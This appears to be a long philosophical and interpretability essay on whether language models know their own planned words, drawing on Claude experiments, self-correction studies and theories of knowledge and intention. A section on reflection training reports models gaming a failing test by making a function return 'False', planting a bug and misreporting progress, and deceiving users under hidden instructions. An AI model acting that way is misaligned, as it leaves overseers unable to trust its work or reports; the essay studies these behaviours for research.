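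Removing the "France" vector from the late workspace layers made the word less likely in both tasks, while removing it from the early ones (layers 38 to 54) mainly affected avoidance. Claude could still name France when asked, but it failed to avoid the word about five times as often as before. Removing the vector for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect, even though the disturbance was the same size.

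Surprisingly, removing a vector that normally promotes "France" made Claude say "France" more. A tendency to say the word can't alone explain this, so some later process must use the early state to rule the word out. Dehaene and Naccache, who had proposed a test of this kind, compare this process to how the prefrontal cortex holds back a prepared response.

Timing may be part of the explanation. Since Claude could still name France, the information must have reached the later layers by another route. It may have arrived in time to produce an answer but too late for the model to choose a different one. Avoiding the word seems to require having it available early. The failure rate rose fivefold from a low base, so Claude may still have succeeded much of the time.

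This is good evidence of control, but "France" came from the sentence Claude had read, not from a plan of its own, and the request to avoid it came before Claude had begun to answer. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether Claude can avoid a word it has chosen itself, such as a planned rhyme.

### Noticing without correcting

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. When it clearly preferred one, they asked again and began its answer for it with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens right after "Option A" or "Option B".

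Claude went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in another 11%. In the one remaining case, it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences.

The researchers also started Claude's answers with factual errors, such as the wrong capital city, and with choices that were obviously wrong for someone else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner choosing more expensive food. Claude argued for these only 3% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, it corrected the mistake or ended its turn. Words such as "false" and "despite" appeared in the J-lens here too, but "BUT" was much weaker than when the answer went against Claude's own preference.

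So "BUT" was strongest where Claude did least to correct itself, and the word alone evidently doesn't trigger a correction. Perhaps Claude's training encourages it to correct facts but not to insist on its own preferences, in which case it could have objected but didn't. Or perhaps the state couldn't affect what Claude wrote. Strengthening or removing "BUT" might help decide between these explanations, but the researchers only observed it. Claude might instead have been preparing to concede a point later in the argument, although "BUT" should then have been just as strong when the researchers began the answer with the option Claude preferred.

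People can also defend choices they didn't make. In a 2005 experiment on *choice blindness*, which Dehaene and Naccache mention, the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Claude's case looks different, since something in the model did register the mismatch. Still, a "BUT" is very weak evidence of a plan, because it suggests only that the model represents something as wrong, not that it also represents the answer it would have given.

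A model might report more when questioned, as Claude Opus 4.1 did when it disowned the inserted word "bread". Nobody asked Sonnet 4.5 whether it stood by its option, so we don't know whether it could have reported the objection it left out of its argument.

### "Damn"

Claude sometimes appears to react to a failure that doesn't show in its output. Gurnee and colleagues told it not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly, but both "bridge" and "damn" appeared in the J-lens.

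They repeated this with 40 concepts. Words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%. In the base model, the version of Claude before its training as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. When the model was told to think about the concept, neither appeared on any trial.

Dehaene and Naccache had suggested looking for error monitoring, part of the self-monitoring they call C2, and they regard this as something similar. The researchers are more cautious because they haven't shown that the failure caused these words. The instruction alone might have caused them, if a model already predicts failure when it reads "don't think about the bridge". Comparing failures with successes would help, but the forbidden concept appeared on nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes.

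Removing "bridge" from the J-space while leaving the instruction in place would be a better test. If "damn" disappeared too, the word is probably a response to the unwanted thought. Checking whether the thought fades after "damn" appears would also help, because fading would make the reaction part of a correction.

### Teaching a model what it would say

If a model uses the same states to reason and to report, changing what it would say about a situation should also change what it does in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call *counterfactual reflection training*.

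Researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start ten thousand tasks and cut each one off at a random turn. They then added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and an answer for the model to learn. In one task, the model had got rid of a failing test by making a function that should save a form just return "False". The answer called this deceptive. The model was trained to give such answers but was never shown how to carry on with the task.

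The model had written these answers itself using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It could therefore explain what was wrong when given the principles. The training removed them, so the model had to produce the same reflections from the situation alone.

The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect, and it never wrote a reflection. In one test, the model summarised its progress after failing to find a software bug and planting one. In another, it played a professional with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. A grader scored each response from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (fully dishonest). The researchers also repeated the tests after removing J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth".

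| Average dishonesty score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Planted bug, ethics words removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden instructions, ethics words removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Training made the model much more honest in both tests. Removing the words undid most of the improvement in the first test and part of it in the second. Nanda's warning about judging a model by what it writes after such a removal applies here, because a model that can't easily use words like "honestly" may find it harder to write a confession even if it still recognises that one is due. The untrained model's score in the first test didn't change after the removal, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because that model was already less inclined to confess.

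The experiment connects what a model would say with what it does more directly than the "BUT" result, where an apparent objection made no difference. However, the correction came from training on thousands of examples. In the bug test, the model admitted to a bug that was already there, and the admission did not correct its plan.

### Corrections in writing

Models that correct themselves in the middle of an answer often do so in writing, with a "Wait" or a "No". By then the model can read its mistake in the text, as any reader could, so the correction may not depend on knowing what it had meant to write.

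Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that models are surprisingly bad at this. He gave 14 open models the same mistakes in two places, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. The *blind spot* is the share of its success that a model loses when the mistake is its own:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{mistake in its own answer})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{mistake in the user's message})}$$

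A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 40% of its own has a blind spot of 50%. The average blind spot was 64.5%. In one example, the model corrects a user who says that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own answer begins with the same mistake, it stops there without comment.

Tsui counts stopping as a failure, but in the preference experiment it only meant that Claude hadn't argued for the wrong option. The 3% figure for factual errors therefore doesn't mean that Claude corrected the other 97%.

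Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often find the right answer when prompted to recheck. Tsui thinks the main cause is training data, which seldom shows an assistant correcting itself. The models he tested were not trained to reason in writing before answering, and the training data for reasoning models contains many such corrections. Tsui had also inserted the mistakes himself. When he instead took errors that models had really made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so a model may not know enough to correct many of its real mistakes.

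McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, disturbed a model's internal activity instead of its text. While Llama-3.3-70B explained how to calculate a probability, they added, at every token, a feature for body positions. The model began to talk about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again, this time mostly about probability. It restarted and improved in 3.8% of nearly 5,000 disturbed answers, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. There were no restarts in 7,892 undisturbed trials.

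Reading the off-topic text was enough to cause restarts, even without a disturbance for the model to sense. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the text to an undisturbed copy of the model as the start of its answer, the copy restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the disturbed model. It also succeeded in about 95% of its attempts, compared with about half.

After restarting, the model stayed fairly well on topic even though the disturbance continued. Having on-topic text to continue doesn't fully explain this. The model's text after a correction scored 54.5 for relevance, but the disturbed model scored only 30.4 when the researchers gave it an equally long on-topic passage to continue, and 8.7 with no passage. The model's own correction may have been more useful context, or restarting may have engaged some process that resists the disturbance. Turning off 26 features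 associated with self-correction lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, but the researchers don't claim to have found a mechanism that monitors the answer.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models seldom retract their wrong answers. It uses steering to show that a model's internal belief about an answer affects whether it retracts that answer. A model that believes its wrong answer is right doesn't retract it. A written correction can therefore also depend on an internal state, but this state concerns whether the answer is true and need not contain any record of what the model had planned to say.

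Sometimes a model states an objection to its answer and still can't correct it. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24, but kept writing 48. "The answer will be stated as 48. No! As 24!" it wrote at one point, and its final answer was 48. This is almost the reverse of the preference experiment, because here the model stated its objection but didn't act on it. Such episodes appear to be rare. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an estimate of about one transcript in 10,000 and adds that the model usually recovers.

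### Corrections before writing

When a model drops a bad plan before writing the planned word, no "Wait" appears in its output, so these corrections are much harder to find. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts and would have missed a model that returned to the subject without comment. They mention earlier work in which later layers compensated for an earlier layer that researchers had disabled. That is a kind of repair, but it could happen without the model representing its goal. The avoidance test is more relevant because Claude had to reject "France" before answering.

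Researchers could use the soldier couplet to test this with a real plan. The user would start by saying that the previous verse ended on "light" and asking for a different ending. Researchers would let Claude plan "fight", replace it with "light" in the stored states up through "Prepared to face", and then let the model continue without further changes. They would first have to check that the replacement produces "morning light" when the user hasn't made the request.

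If Claude wrote "morning light" despite the request, it would have failed to correct the plan in time, even if it apologised afterwards. If it wrote "morning" and then switched to another word, it would have caught the forbidden ending only at the last moment. If it wrote "coming fight", it would have changed the plan early enough to choose the word before the rhyme as well.

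## Whose plan is it: the network's, the conversation's or the assistant character's?

Suppose a user is writing a play in verse and asks Claude to speak as the villain, a host who murders his visitors. After the villain's first line, "I greet my guests with cakes and wine", the model forms a planning state for "dine" at the line break and continues "And bury them before they dine". Suppose also that the model could name the planned word partway through the second line, reason about it and replace it. We would still have to decide who knew the plan, because the villain intends to kill his guests but, as a character in the play, isn't thinking about rhymes.

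Dennett's distinction between a whole agent and its parts works only if we can tell what the whole is. With people this is seldom a problem, because one body, one memory and one character normally go together. In a language model they are separate, so "the model knows" could refer to several things. It could mean the trained network, which is used in a vast number of conversations at once, or a single forward pass, the run through the layers that produces one token. It could also mean one running conversation, or the helpful assistant the model plays by default.

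### Role play all the way down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an actor. They distinguish a *simulator* from the characters it can generate, called *simulacra*. The simulator consists of the base model (the network before its training as an assistant), the program that picks each token, and the user interface. It is more powerful than the characters in that they exist only through it, but weaker in that a character can at least play the role of a full agent with its own goals.

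Shanahan and his co-authors regard the assistant as a role too, not the actor who plays the villain. They write that "it is role-play all the way down". On their view, the plan to end on "dine" has no obvious owner, because the simulator that produces the line isn't the kind of thing that has plans, and the characters only pretend to have them.

This account fits the murder better than the rhyme. The villain's intention is pretence because nobody dies, but the rhyme's planning state does help to produce the line, and replacing that state would change the line. Shanahan and his co-authors make a similar concession about actions, since they think that if a chatbot can send email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to look moot.

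The character may also be less definite than the line suggests. *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a model as playing a distribution of characters at once. Before the second line begins, the conversation might fit either a villain who boasts or one who regrets his crimes. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at its line break. A planning state could therefore form before there is a single villain whose plan it could be.

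### The conversation as the subject

The philosopher David Chalmers looks for something more stable. In his 2025 paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether they have real minds. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list what he requires of such an entity. It must process what we write and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires that match the ones we ascribe to it, and form a single system.

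The trained network fails as a candidate for the quasi-agent because it is an abstract function that doesn't change as a conversation goes on, and it behaves very differently in different conversations. The hardware fails too, because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, while each server handles many conversations at once. A better candidate is the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. But a service can switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent with the *thread*, the series of virtual instances that run the conversation one after another.

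Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks nothing lasts long enough to be the subject. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one forward pass to the next, and that this is far too little for a continuing mind. If he is right, the lasting partner that users seem to be talking to is an illusion.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more than the transcript. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it can draw on 100 earlier positions through 8 channels in each of 80 layers. That makes 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin say attention also carries forward the state for "rabbit", which they regard as similar to an intention.

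The number of links shows how much information can pass between positions, but not how much of that information resembles a memory or an intention. Birch is also right that the text and the weights determine a model's stored states when no one intervenes, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed that changing only those states can change the model's answers.

Suppose the service replaces the model just after "His hunger". The new model can't use the old one's stored states, so it reads the text from the start and builds its own. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that it might then write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit", without ever having planned "rabbit". If the same model instead moves to another server, it reconstructs essentially the same states, including the plan. They conclude that a change of model brings a new mind, so they prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread. This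 seems right for plans, because on the thread view one subject would drop its planned ending and adopt another for no reason.

### Can a character be a subject?

But a conversation can contain very different characters, which counts against treating it as one mind. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider whether some characters could be subjects themselves. They use *persona* only for a stable set of dispositions that can be recognised when it returns and amounts to a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values.

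In a 2026 study, Christina Lu and colleagues had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and bohemian. The researchers averaged each model's internal activity for each role. Four directions in that activity accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, while it took nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction, the *Assistant Axis*, runs from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon.

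Few roles seem to be personas in this sense. The assistant is the clearest case. Another is an "evil" character that emerges when developers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and the model starts giving malicious answers on other topics. Beckmann and Butlin cite work on the difference between playing a character and adopting it as a persona, using Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not.

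Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways of counting minds by persona. On one of them, the *instance-persona* view, a mind is the stretch of one conversation during which a single persona is active. If the persona changed after "And bury them", a new mind would begin with the previous mind's half-finished plan, because the stored states would still be there. They accept that this is a real drawback. People whose characters change after a brain injury also keep their memories, and we usually say they are the same people.

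On the *model-persona* view, a mind consists of the mechanisms in a network that produce a given persona, wherever it appears. The same assistant could then be planning "dine" in one conversation and "fight" in another, with no connection between the plans. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar case with contradictory beliefs, and treat the conversations as branches of one mind that have had different experiences. They leave open the choice between these two views and the virtual instance. The model-persona view depends on personas having natural boundaries, and the evidence for that is still partial.

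### What training as an assistant adds

If the assistant is a subject, its point of view should show up inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for that point of view by comparing a finished version of Claude with its base model. The base model already has a J-space and relies on it, so learning to predict text is enough to produce one.

In one prompt, the user mentions taking Tylenol and says that "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, which is dangerous. At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, the J-lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" in the base model for both doses. In the finished model, it showed "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose.

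The researchers also wrote nine prompts in which someone mentions a recent death while asking a practical question, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. The base and finished models answered with similar sympathy, and words such as "sorry" and "grief" reached the top of the J-lens in both as they replied. These words were also at or near the top while the finished model was still reading the user's message, more so than in the base model. A base model has to predict the user's next words as well as the assistant's. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that training as an assistant removes the need to predict the user's words, which leaves room for the assistant's reactions.

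Butlin and colleagues suggest that a base model takes different points of view at different times, and that training it as an assistant draws it towards one that persists. If they are right, information can be available throughout a system even though no lasting character has it. Gurnee and colleagues also separate access from selfhood, though they acknowledge that a base model might have a self they wouldn't recognise.

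Role play tests this point of view. The researchers asked Claude to play 40 characters, including a demon, a cynic and a poet, and also gave it 12 long conversations in which the assistant gradually stopped behaving like Claude. At the marker that opens the assistant's turn, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly in the J-lens, although "disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the text. Neither word ranked highly when Claude was being itself, or at any time in the base model reading the same transcripts.

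Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model registers that it is playing someone else and will reply differently than it normally would. If so, the assistant character is still present while the villain speaks. But Claude might instead have been preparing to add a disclaimer. The researchers only read these states and did not alter them. If removing "fictional" made Claude pursue the villain's aims outside the play, that would be better evidence that the state keeps the two characters separate.

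An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin complicates this picture. They used a conversation that gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to say that it is conscious. In one version, they held the model near the assistant end of the Assistant Axis whenever it was replying. This barely changed its position on the axis while it read the user's messages, which suggests that the axis represented the user during those messages. The assistant's reactions in Claude may not lie along this axis, or the two models may differ.

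In a second experiment, they edited the stored states from the model's own earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant character. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. A character can therefore persist through a conversation in stored states, as a plan can, even if the character isn't active throughout.

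### Who planned to end on "dine"?

The answer for the villain's line depends on the candidate.

| Candidate | Is the plan its own? |
|---|---|
| Trained network | No. The weights are the same in every conversation. What belongs to the network is the lasting ability to prepare a rhyme |
| Forward pass at the line break | It forms the state but is over before the line begins, so it can't carry out the plan or answer for it |
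| Running conversation | Yes, if the state can be used for report, reasoning and correction. Otherwise it is a state of a part |
| Assistant playing the villain | Possibly, as the writer of the line, if the assistant can use the state when it steps out of the role |
| Villain as a role | No. He plans a murder, and the rhyme is none of his doing |
| Villain as a persona | Possibly, because no assistant would remain behind him to be the writer |

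To test whether the plan belongs to the assistant or the villain, we could replace "dine" with "vine" in the planning state, so that the line would become "And bury them beneath the vine". We would stop the model after "And bury them" and end the swap. In one run, the user would then step out of the play and ask which word the line will end on. In another, a character in the play would ask the villain where the bodies are.

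If the first answer is "vine", the assistant can use the state as a plan for a line of verse. If the villain also says that the bodies are under the vine, the state has supplied a fact about his garden, but this doesn't make the rhyme his plan. The conversation contains both answers and has the information in either case, whereas each character has it only as something that fits that character's role.

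### Do we need a person at all?

We could avoid choosing a subject by drawing the distinction between any whole system and its parts. Drayson notes that cognitive scientists already use "person" this loosely, and we can ask whether a rat's aversion to a food affects anything else it does without first settling what a rat is. For a language model, the running conversation is the convenient whole because it includes forming the plan, writing the line and answering any questions.

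This keeps nearly everything that experiments can measure. We can test for both of Stich's marks without deciding whether the conversation is anyone. The philosopher Neil Levy, whom Butlin and colleagues discuss, offers some support. He thinks access consciousness matters because it makes information available to "the processing systems constitutive of the agent". If an agent is made up of such systems, we don't have to look for a further person behind them. But we still have to say which systems count, and the results depend on that choice. For example, a state that is available throughout one forward pass may be unavailable afterwards.

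Evans's test is affected more, because the projects that a state serves have to belong to someone. The assistant wants to help the user finish the play, and the villain wants to hide the bodies. If the assistant tells the user about the vine and the villain lies to a detective about it, the state has served two opposed aims. A single person who did both would seem to be adapting their behaviour to their goals, but in a conversation this may only show that two characters draw on the same information. In that case, the "projects" are whatever tasks the prompt sets.

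If we accept the reply, we also lose explanation by reasons, which Hornsby thought was the point of the personal level. We could say that a state for "dine" caused the words "before they", but not that anyone chose those words to reach the rhyme.

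## Does knowing one's plan require that the plan be available?

Suppose we count the running conversation as the whole system, so that the planning state for "dine" is a state of one of its parts. What more that state must do for the conversation to know its plan depends on what knowledge is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, no definition that philosophers have proposed has won wide acceptance. We can still ask what each account implies for a planning state, and whether that account seems right about people.

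### Can a causal role be enough?

Someone who thinks a model can know its plan without being able to do much with it might begin with *reliabilism*. The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed this theory in the 1970s. He held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe the process or offer any evidence. Philosophers often illustrate this with chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. In the usual version of the story, they are almost always right but have no idea how they do it. It would be harsh to deny that they know which chicks are female.

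By this standard, a model could know its coming rhyme without being able to say how it chose the word. A state for "fight" at the line break is also a fairly reliable sign that the line will end with that word. But it is reliable mainly because it helps cause that ending, and a thought can make itself true without being knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of someone who trips partly because she thinks she will trip. Her thought doesn't come true by coincidence, but she didn't know that she would trip. A reliabilist would have to explain why the model's plan counts as knowledge when her thought does not.

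The comparison with the sorters also assumes that a planning state is like a belief. The sorters can't say how they recognise a female chick, but they can say that it is female, put it in the right box and tell the farmer how many there are. Goldman's theory doesn't require them to have access to the grounds of their belief, but it assumes they have one. By Stich's two marks, it is doubtful that every planning state resembles a belief.

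Perhaps knowledge doesn't require belief. Colin Radford argued for this in 1966 with the example of Jean, a French Canadian who insists that he knows no English history. In Ambardekar's retelling, in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, a friend quizzes Jean, who needs prompting before he can answer. Some of his answers are right because he once learned the dates, though he has forgotten learning them. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, discuss a similar case, the *unconfident examinee*. Kate has memorised the year Queen Elizabeth died and is relieved to find it is the last question on her history test. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", feeling that she is only guessing.

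Many people would say that Kate knew the date but didn't believe, at that moment, that it was 1603. *Knowing Without Believing* (2011) presents five such cases, with survey evidence that this reaction is not unusual. Rose and Schaffer reply that Kate does believe it, because the belief is still stored even though panic stops it from coming to mind.

If Radford is right, a model could know its plan while denying that it had one. When asked about its couplet, it might repeat the common view that language models only choose the next word, and then say "fight" when made to guess. This is a reason not to take a model's denials at face value. It doesn't show that a causal role is enough for knowing the plan, because Kate and Jean both manage to answer the question.

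A blindsight patient also gives right answers that feel like guesses, but we are much less inclined to say that he knows what is in his blind area. The difference seems to be that Kate, once she has calmed down, can use the date for any purpose, such as working out how long Elizabeth reigned or correcting a friend. The patient can't do this with the line in his blind area, however calm he is. So Kate's case supports the demand for availability, because we credit her with knowledge on the grounds that the date is widely available to her and panic has only blocked it briefly.

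The last argument for causal role is that tacit knowledge, as Davies defines it, is already a kind of knowledge. Like ordinary knowledge, it explains why someone succeeds across many cases. It can also be mistaken, since a learner's internal rule for forming plurals may be wrong. We also say that people know their own language.

However, the visual system's measurement of the difference between the two eyes' images also has the first two features. It explains success across many scenes, and it can be wrong. A defender of tacit knowledge could accept that a woman who sees that the chair is nearer also tacitly knows about this difference. Nobody need object as long as we keep the word "tacitly", but the word then makes the same distinction that "unavailable" did. We still haven't learned whether she knows about the difference in the way she knows about the chair.

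### Knowledge as an ability to act on facts

The philosopher John Hyman agrees with Radford that knowledge isn't a kind of belief, but he thinks it is an ability. On his account, a person knows that $p$ if and only if the fact that $p$ can be that person's reason for doing, believing, wanting or doubting something. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, illustrates this with the fact that the pangolin is endangered. Someone who knows this can, for that reason, give money to a wildlife charity, expect to find the pangolin on a list of endangered species, or urge a friend not to eat pangolin meat.

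Hyman's account also handles the problem Edmund Gettier raised for definitions of knowledge in 1963, that some justified true beliefs are not knowledge. On the day of the Wimbledon final, Henry sees John McEnroe beat Jimmy Connors on television and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. The cameras have failed, and the broadcaster is showing last year's match. Meanwhile McEnroe is beating Connors again, so Henry is right by luck. He also infers that his brother, who had bet on McEnroe, has won £100. Henry infers this because he *thinks* McEnroe is the champion, and the fact itself doesn't guide him. Campbell points out that it sounds wrong to say he infers it because McEnroe is the champion.

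In a review of Hyman's *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, Buckareff (2016) describes Hyman's view that knowledge is the ability to be guided by a fact, but isn't entirely convinced by it. One objection, from *Is Knowledge the Ability to ϕ for the Reason That P?* (2014), is that a fact can guide people who don't know it. For example, a driver in a region full of fake barns might happen to look at the only real one and stop to photograph it. He seems to stop because there is a barn there, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, since he would have been fooled anywhere else on the road. Campbell finds such arguments unpersuasive. Even if they succeed, they show that knowledge takes more than Hyman says, so they don't support the view that it takes less.

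On Hyman's account, a model seems at first to know its planned word. When Qwen-3 14B writes "an" because "accountant" is coming, the coming noun appears to be its reason. The account requires only that the fact can be a reason for *something*, so a single use would be enough.

But "because" can introduce a cause that isn't a reason. Evans's rat avoids the food because the food made it ill, and it would avoid the food whatever else it wanted. A reason can lead to different actions depending on what the agent is trying to do. Knowing that a path is icy gives me a reason to avoid it when I am walking to work, and a reason to take it when I want to go sliding. A state that always leads to the same action doesn't give the agent a reason for anything, because the agent can't weigh it against anything or combine it with anything else.

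We could test this with "accountant" by asking the model to write a text for a grammar class in which every "a" and "an" is wrong. If the upcoming noun can serve as a reason, the state for "accountant" should now help to produce "a", and replacing it with the state for "biologist" should produce "an". If the state always pushes towards "an", the model will have to overcome it to do what we asked. When Claude avoided naming France, a state that normally promotes "France" similarly helped it to say something else.

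Hyman's account therefore doesn't require a minimum number of uses. One use could be enough if the state's effect on it depended on what the model had been asked to do. In practice, a state that can have opposite effects on the same choice is probably available to many processes, so the account comes close to requiring availability.

### The question "Why?"

On both accounts so far, a plan is a fact like any other, which the model may or may not have found out. Anscombe (1957) thought that people know their intentional actions in a different way. *Intention* defines these as actions to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. If I say I knocked a cup off the table because I was startled, I have answered "Why?" but haven't given a reason for acting.

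Her best-known example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm up and down to work the pump, works the pump to fill the house's water supply, and fills the supply to kill the people who live there. These are several descriptions of one action, and he acts intentionally under each of them because he knows that he is doing it. The pump may also be squeaking. If we ask why he is making that noise and he replies, "I was not aware I was doing that", the question does not apply, and he is not making the noise intentionally.

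He also doesn't have to watch his arm to find out what he is up to. Anscombe illustrates how this differs from an observer's knowledge with a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. The two lists may be identical, but if both have "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should put the margarine back. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*, since the detective's list has to fit the basket, whereas the basket has to fit the shopper's list.

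When the shopper takes margarine by accident, his mistake is one of performance. Campbell gives an everyday example of this kind of mistake, in which I think I am drinking my coffee but have picked up yours. When you tell me, I put your cup down and pick up my own instead of just accepting that I am drinking your coffee, because I meant to drink mine.

Campbell concludes that practical knowledge rests on an intention, as ordinary knowledge rests on a belief. She supports this by considering what is left when knowledge fails. Suppose I tell a friend that I am going to the bar, but then meet my housemate and absent-mindedly walk home with her. When the friend rings, I say that I meant to go, not that all the evidence suggested I was going. If Campbell is right, a planning state could be knowledge without being a belief about how the line will end, so we should ask whether it works like the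 shopper's list.

### Is a planned rhyme on the shopper's list?

A language model learns to predict text that other people wrote. When it reads someone else's couplet, a state for "night" may form at the line break, and if the poem then ends on "light", the state was wrong. When the model writes a couplet, the same machinery produces the same sort of state, but the program now builds the line from the model's own predictions. The state for "night" could therefore be like a detective's list while the model reads, because it has to match what someone else wrote, and like a shopper's list while the model writes, because it helps determine what gets written.

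During writing, the words follow the state, as when swapping the state changed "coming fight" to "morning light". The state differs in this respect from the detective's list, because altering that list would not change what is in the basket.

We also need to know what happens when a word is wrong but nobody has altered the state. The program sometimes picks an unlikely token at random, like the margarine in the basket. Suppose it picks "beneath" in the invented line about the stone. If the rest of the line still leads to "stone", the state is setting a standard for the words. If the state changes to "tree" because trees are more usual things to rest beneath, it is following the words, as a detective's record would. The main couplet experiments altered the state and observed the line, so they don't show which of these happens.

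In weaker models the list may contain only one item. When Hanna and Ameisen gave the larger Qwen-3 models a new rhyme, the models often reached it, but the words in the middle of the line did little to lead up to it. Such a plan guides too little of the line to count as a standard for the whole line.

Even if a planning state has the right direction of fit, that doesn't show that the model knows what it is doing, because a thermostat has the same direction of fit and nobody thinks it knows what it is doing. A thermostat set to 20 degrees heats the room until the room matches the setting, and if the room stays cold, the fault is in the heating. Campbell avoids the phrase "direction of fit" because she thinks the metaphor does more harm than good. She prefers to say that an intention sets a standard for the performance. The thermostat's standard is ours, since we chose the 20 degrees and we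 are the ones who mind when the room is cold.

Anscombe's own condition is awareness under a description. She borrows a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". This seems to suit a planning state perfectly, since the state for "fight" helps to cause the word "fight". But Anscombe didn't mainly mean that kind of causing. She meant that the agent's grasp of the action makes it the action that it is. The man is poisoning a household, and not just moving water that happens to be poisoned, because that is how he understands what he is doing. (Whether she thought that such knowledge also pushes events along, as a planning state does, is a matter of dispute among her interpreters.)

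We would therefore have to show that the model understands "fight" as the word that will end its line. One way is to ask it Anscombe's question, "Why?" Asking "Why did you plan to end on 'fight'?" would be useless because it gives the answer away. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same difficulty about people, who may learn what they are doing from being asked why they are doing it. It would be better to stop the model after "Prepared to face the coming" and ask why it chose "coming". "To lead up to 'fight'" would be the right kind of answer, if it changed when researchers swapped the planning state. "I was not aware I was leading up to anything" would rule out that description, even if the planning state had made the line end on "fight".

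The model also must not infer its answer from the text. Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it, and a model that works out its ending from "Prepared to face the" is observing itself. People may not meet this standard either. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that we know our own actions through the same processes we use to understand other people's, but with more information. If he is right, a model that infers its plan from the text differs from us mainly in how much other information it has.

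### Davidson's carbon copies

On Anscombe's account, intentional action requires knowledge, so a model that didn't know its plan couldn't be carrying it out intentionally. Most philosophers reject this requirement. Kneer attributes the near-universal rejection mainly to an example from Donald Davidson, in which a man writes heavily on a pad to make ten legible carbon copies. The man neither knows nor feels confident that the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. But Davidson says that if all ten copies are coming out, the man is certainly making them intentionally. In another of Davidson's examples, a man writes a will to provide for his children and is never sure that it will work.

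A model planning a rhyme is in much the same position. Even if its state for "fight" is strong, the program may pick another word at random. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted a planned word, the line ended with it 70% of the time. A model with that success rate could not know how its line will end, though it might still be trying to end it with the planned word.

One reply to Davidson splits his example into two cases. Usually, a man who finds that he has made only five copies can make five more. He may well know that he *is making* ten copies, even though he doesn't know that this attempt will produce them, just as someone can be crossing a street and never reach the other side. If he has only one attempt, perhaps in a competition, he may not know that he is making ten. But then his success would be partly luck, and it is doubtful whether he makes them intentionally. Kirley (2022), in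 *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, criticises this reply and distinguishes a success that surprises the agent from one that is a fluke. A skilled copier could be surprised that the tenth copy was legible even though it was not a fluke.

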